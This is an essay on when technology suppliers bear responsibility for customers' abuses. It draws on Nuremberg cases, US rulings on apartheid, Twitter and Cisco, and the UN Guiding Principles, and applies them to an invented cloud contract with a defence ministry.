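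Tesch's lawyer argued that it was no war crime to supply a material with legitimate uses. Weinbacher's lawyer said that killing even a million people took so little gas, compared with killing insects, that nobody would have noticed it in the firm's sales. Both men were convicted. The argument about quantities still has some force for suppliers who really don't know how their product is used. It applies well to cloud storage, because the recordings behind an air strike may be a tiny share of what a customer stores. Judges at Nuremberg later acquitted managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben of charges over the same gas, because the evidence didn't show that they knew about the murders.

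In 1949 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that Karl Rasche, an executive of the Dresdner Bank, had known that the bank's loans financed SS businesses that used concentration-camp labour. It acquitted him on the charge concerning those loans because knowledge alone was not enough, though it convicted him on others. The judges compared him to a merchant who sells materials to a builder, knowing that the house will be used for an unlawful purpose. They thought such a sale might well be immoral but was hardly a crime.

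Sixty years later, in *Ntsebeza v. Daimler* (2009), a judge in the Southern District of New York used both cases to decide whether victims of apartheid could sue companies that had done business with the South African government. She reasoned that the cases differed in the kind of help given, because money and building materials are interchangeable, whereas the gas was the means of committing the crime. She sorted the allegations against the companies in much the same way.

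| Alleged supply | Decision in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Population databases that IBM and Fujitsu designed to enforce racial laws | Claim of aiding apartheid could proceed |
| Ordinary IBM computers for prisons, the armed forces and arms makers | Claims of aiding torture and killings dismissed |
| Daimler's military vehicles and parts | Claims of aiding killings and apartheid could proceed |
| Ordinary cars and trucks that Ford and General Motors sold to the security forces | Claims dismissed |
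| Loans from Barclays and UBS | Claims dismissed |

One group of plaintiffs described the Ford and General Motors vehicles as specialised military equipment, and the judge let those claims proceed, so a vehicle's design mattered more than who bought it.

IBM allegedly said of its South African business, "It's not really our policy to tell our customers how to conduct themselves." The judge called this wilful blindness. But she did not think that computers that improved an arms maker's logistics gave substantial help with killing. By the same reasoning, a cloud service that helps an army plan faster would probably count as ordinary business, even if the army gained a great deal from it.

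Her explanation doesn't fit the gas perfectly. She wrote that goods "specifically designed to kill" or injure people have a closer link to the crime, but Tesch's firm sold a pesticide. Its link to murder came from how the SS used it and what Tesch knew. A general-purpose product can therefore be used to commit a crime without being redesigned, so design is a less reliable test than the table suggests.

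The ruling also decided only which allegations could proceed. No claim went to trial, and the Southern District of New York later refused to let the plaintiffs in *In re South African Apartheid Litigation* amend their remaining claims against Ford and IBM.

### Off the shelf or made to order

The US Supreme Court has been most protective of services that anybody can use. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, arguing that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. All nine justices rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). They found that the companies' relationship with ISIS was as distant as their relationship with most users, and that creating a platform was no more blameworthy than creating email or mobile phones. According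 to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the decision rested chiefly on the service being off the shelf and ISIS getting no better treatment than anybody else.

The justices criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of asking whether the companies had culpably taken part in the attack. They thus rejected capability contribution as the main test of blame, although critics of infrastructure want reviewers to give it more attention. The justices also found that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering illicit use. By analogy, the newspaper report in year three would not by itself make the cloud company liable for storing the calls.

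The analogy is limited because the law in that case concerns terrorism, and a defence ministry is not much like an anonymous Twitter user. It negotiates a contract, and it may deal with account managers and engineers who have security clearances. The justices also said that the more help a company gives, the weaker the evidence of its knowledge can be, and vice versa. A supplier that works closely with a ministry could therefore lose the protection that Twitter had.

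A case against Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, concerned custom-built technology. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that police used to find people they then tortured. They also alleged that Cisco had marketed its services as useful for the crackdown on Falun Gong, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*.

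In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the case against Cisco to proceed. The judges relied partly on the conviction of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, whose help to rebels in Sierra Leone had included satellite phones. The tribunal that convicted him had held that even innocuous items can assist crimes, and that an item's effect matters more than what it is. The appeals judges therefore gave little weight to the lawful uses of China's Golden Shield system. They also thought Cisco's alleged help mattered more because China couldn't then build an equivalent system itself.

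The Supreme Court ended the case on 23 June 2026. As White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains, the court held that neither of the two laws the plaintiffs relied on, the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act, allows suits for aiding and abetting. The majority reasoned that only Congress can create such claims. The justices didn't decide that custom surveillance software is acceptable or that the allegations were false.

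Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling shut out virtually every future victim relying on the Alien Tort Statute to sue over a violation of international law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026). David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, also criticized the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. Although he had filed a brief for the plaintiffs, his description of the ruling's effect is fair, because foreign victims have lost their main route to sue in American courts.

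EFF (2016) argued in its brief that a ruling against Cisco would not make companies liable merely for selling general-purpose products. After the appeals court ruled, EFF's *Google and Amazon* warned those two companies about their own legal risk. The Supreme Court's decision has removed much of that risk in the United States.

Taken together, the cases contain three tests:

- **Knowledge.** The supplier must know that its help will assist a crime. Some American courts have gone further and required it to share the criminal's purpose.
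- **Tailoring.** Courts are more likely to blame a supplier that adapted its product or service to the abuse than one that sold an ordinary product.
- **Substantial effect.** The help must make a real difference to the crime, but the crime need not have been impossible without it.

The custom search tool would probably meet all three tests, because the company builds it after the newspaper report and in order to rank suspects. Standard storage meets none in year one. A court that followed the appeals judges in the Cisco case might find that storage supplied after the report met the tests of knowledge and substantial effect, but one that followed the apartheid ruling would probably call it ordinary business.

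These tests are better suited to deciding whether a supplier deserves punishment after the harm than to deciding beforehand whether something needs checking. The cloud company could be innocent of any crime in year two and still be well placed to notice that a customer had started transcribing millions of phone calls.

### What a review of uses can miss

Tailoring happens gradually. Before the company's engineers build the search tool, they may spend an afternoon helping the ministry adjust the translation tool to a local dialect. Then they may set up a separate storage area or recommend a faster way to search transcripts. Microsoft customised part of its cloud for Unit 8200, and OpenAI's contract provides for its engineers to work with combatant commands. A simple sign that ordinary support has become tailoring is that the engineers can't do the job without knowing what the customer wants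 to achieve, and at that point they also know enough to ask questions.

Reviewers who look at one use at a time can also miss harms that come from many users depending on the same product. Suppose three offices in the ministry check each proposed target, and each office misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on the same language model, and it misleads them in the same cases, one error in ten gets through. A reviewer who examined any one office would find the same one-in-ten miss rate either way. Only a reviewer who examined the shared model, or all three offices together, would discover that the second and third checks catch nothing the first missed.

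This is a strong reason to examine widely used models directly, including their error rate across a whole organisation. It applies less to storage, although an outage could still stop many users from working at once.

Scrutiny can also come too late. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change while it is new and nobody knows much about its effects, and that by the time people understand them, change has become slow and expensive. In the first year, the ministry can copy its files and leave the cloud company. By the fourth, the ministry's officers depend on the search tool for their daily work, so a reviewer who finds a serious fault may have to choose between tolerating it and disrupting operations.

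An earlier review wouldn't solve this by itself, because the ministry would barely have used the service yet. But the two sides can agree early how either could stop the service and how the ministry would move its data. They can do this without predicting what the ministry will do, and it keeps a later review from becoming a formality.

### "Somebody else would sell it"

After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had refused. The court still sentenced Tesch to death. The same claim is common in debates about military technology. It is sometimes true, but that doesn't settle whether it excuses the seller.

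A supplier often can't excuse a sale by saying that its refusal would have made little difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained the problem with this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If that excused one, it would excuse both, and nobody would be to blame for a murder. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone changes nothing. Cloud companies are in a similar position when each could truthfully say that its own refusal would barely slow an army, but a refusal by all of them would slow it a great deal.

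In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case for anyone who thinks refusal is always right. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can take a job in a laboratory that develops them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George still had good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But many readers are drawn to the opposite answer. Similarly, if a cautious cloud company withdraws, a careless one may serve the ministry instead.

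That is a respectable reason to stay only if the cautious company does something its rival wouldn't, such as insisting on checks of translated calls.

The law gives little weight to whether a supplier could have been replaced. The Southern District of New York said an accessory can be liable even if the criminal could have found help elsewhere. But it also dismissed claims over bank loans without requiring proof that another lender was available, and said the result would be the same even if the government couldn't have obtained the funds otherwise. The appeals judges in the Cisco case came closest to counting replaceability when they treated Cisco's help as more important because China lacked equivalent technology.

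The fact that a supplier can be replaced is most useful for designing rules. If one company's refusal achieves little because rivals will sell, the sensible response is a rule that covers every domestic supplier. Foreign suppliers could still sell, but domestic companies could no longer excuse a sale by saying that a domestic rival would have made it. That excuse is weakest for custom engineering, because few companies may have engineers with security clearance who already know the ministry's systems, whereas dozens can rent out storage.

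### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the most detailed attempt to set duties for suppliers according to how closely they are connected to a harm. They divide a company's involvement into three levels. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011. They are not legally binding, but many large companies, including Microsoft, say they follow them.

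| Involvement | In the invented contract | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own staff unlawfully search the calls and expose a caller | Stop, and help to provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | It builds the search tool, knowing how the ministry chooses targets | Stop contributing, press the ministry to end the remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy |
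| The harm is directly linked to its products through a business relationship | The ministry misuses standard storage without the company's help | Use whatever influence it has to prevent the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

A company that is only linked to a harm doesn't have to provide a remedy, so suppliers have a reason to describe themselves that way. In 2017 some large banks suggested that they would not normally contribute to harm through their customers' operations. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who had led the drafting of the principles, replied that contributing and being linked form a continuum. A company's position on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how it responded. By that standard, a banker who knew what Rasche knew could hardly claim to be only linked to the harm.

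A company's level of involvement can therefore change even if its product doesn't. If the cloud company reads the newspaper report and does nothing, providing ordinary storage may become a way of contributing to the harm. Under the principles, a company should also keep checking for risks as its work and its customers' circumstances change, so one review when the contract is signed isn't enough.

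In September 2025, the day after Microsoft disabled some services for the Israeli military, Human Rights Watch and five partner organisations wrote to the company. They called the decision a positive step, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), but asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and other government bodies, suspend any product or service that was contributing to abuses, and end the relationship where it found such a contribution. They also argued that companies should check their customers more thoroughly in a war, because the risk of serious abuse is higher.

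Re-examining every contract with one military customer is demanding but practical, because the list is short and the cost argument supports reviewing short lists. Suspending every product that contributes to abuse is harder. Microsoft has promised its customers privacy, so it can't read the ministry's files, and one email account may serve both a hospital and an intelligence unit. A supplier could act on the second request only with good outside evidence or the customer's cooperation.

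### Where the supplier's duties would begin

Each view gives a different starting point in the invented contract.

| View | When the cloud company's duties begin |
|---|---|
| Regulate uses | When it builds the search tool, because it is then making an application; before that, the duties fall on the ministry |
| The 2009 apartheid ruling | When it builds the search tool, if it knows the purpose |
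| *Taamneh*, by analogy | When it gives the ministry special help; the newspaper report alone is not enough |
| Shared dependence | Before the ministry signs, if many important users already rely on the product |
| Lock-in | At signing, while leaving is still cheap |
| "Somebody else would sell it" | Not while a rival would sell the same thing, so perhaps never |
| UN Guiding Principles | Before signing, with stronger duties after the report and for the search tool |

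Nearly everyone who accepts that suppliers have any duties would apply them to the search tool. They disagree mainly about storage and translation, the services that most infrastructure contracts start with.

It seems right for the company to have light duties from the start with a customer like this one. Before signing, it could ask what the ministry plans to do, record who may reopen that question, and agree how the service would end. It could do all this without reviewing a storage account as if it were a weapon. The translation tools deserve a closer look once the ministry uses them on intercepted calls, and the ministry should do most of that work because it can see the recordings and the results. After the newspaper report, the company should refuse to build the search tool until an independent reviewer with the necessary clearance has examined how the ministry uses the calls. If the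 ministry won't allow that, the company will at least have learned that its customer refuses independent review, even though it still won't know what is in the files.
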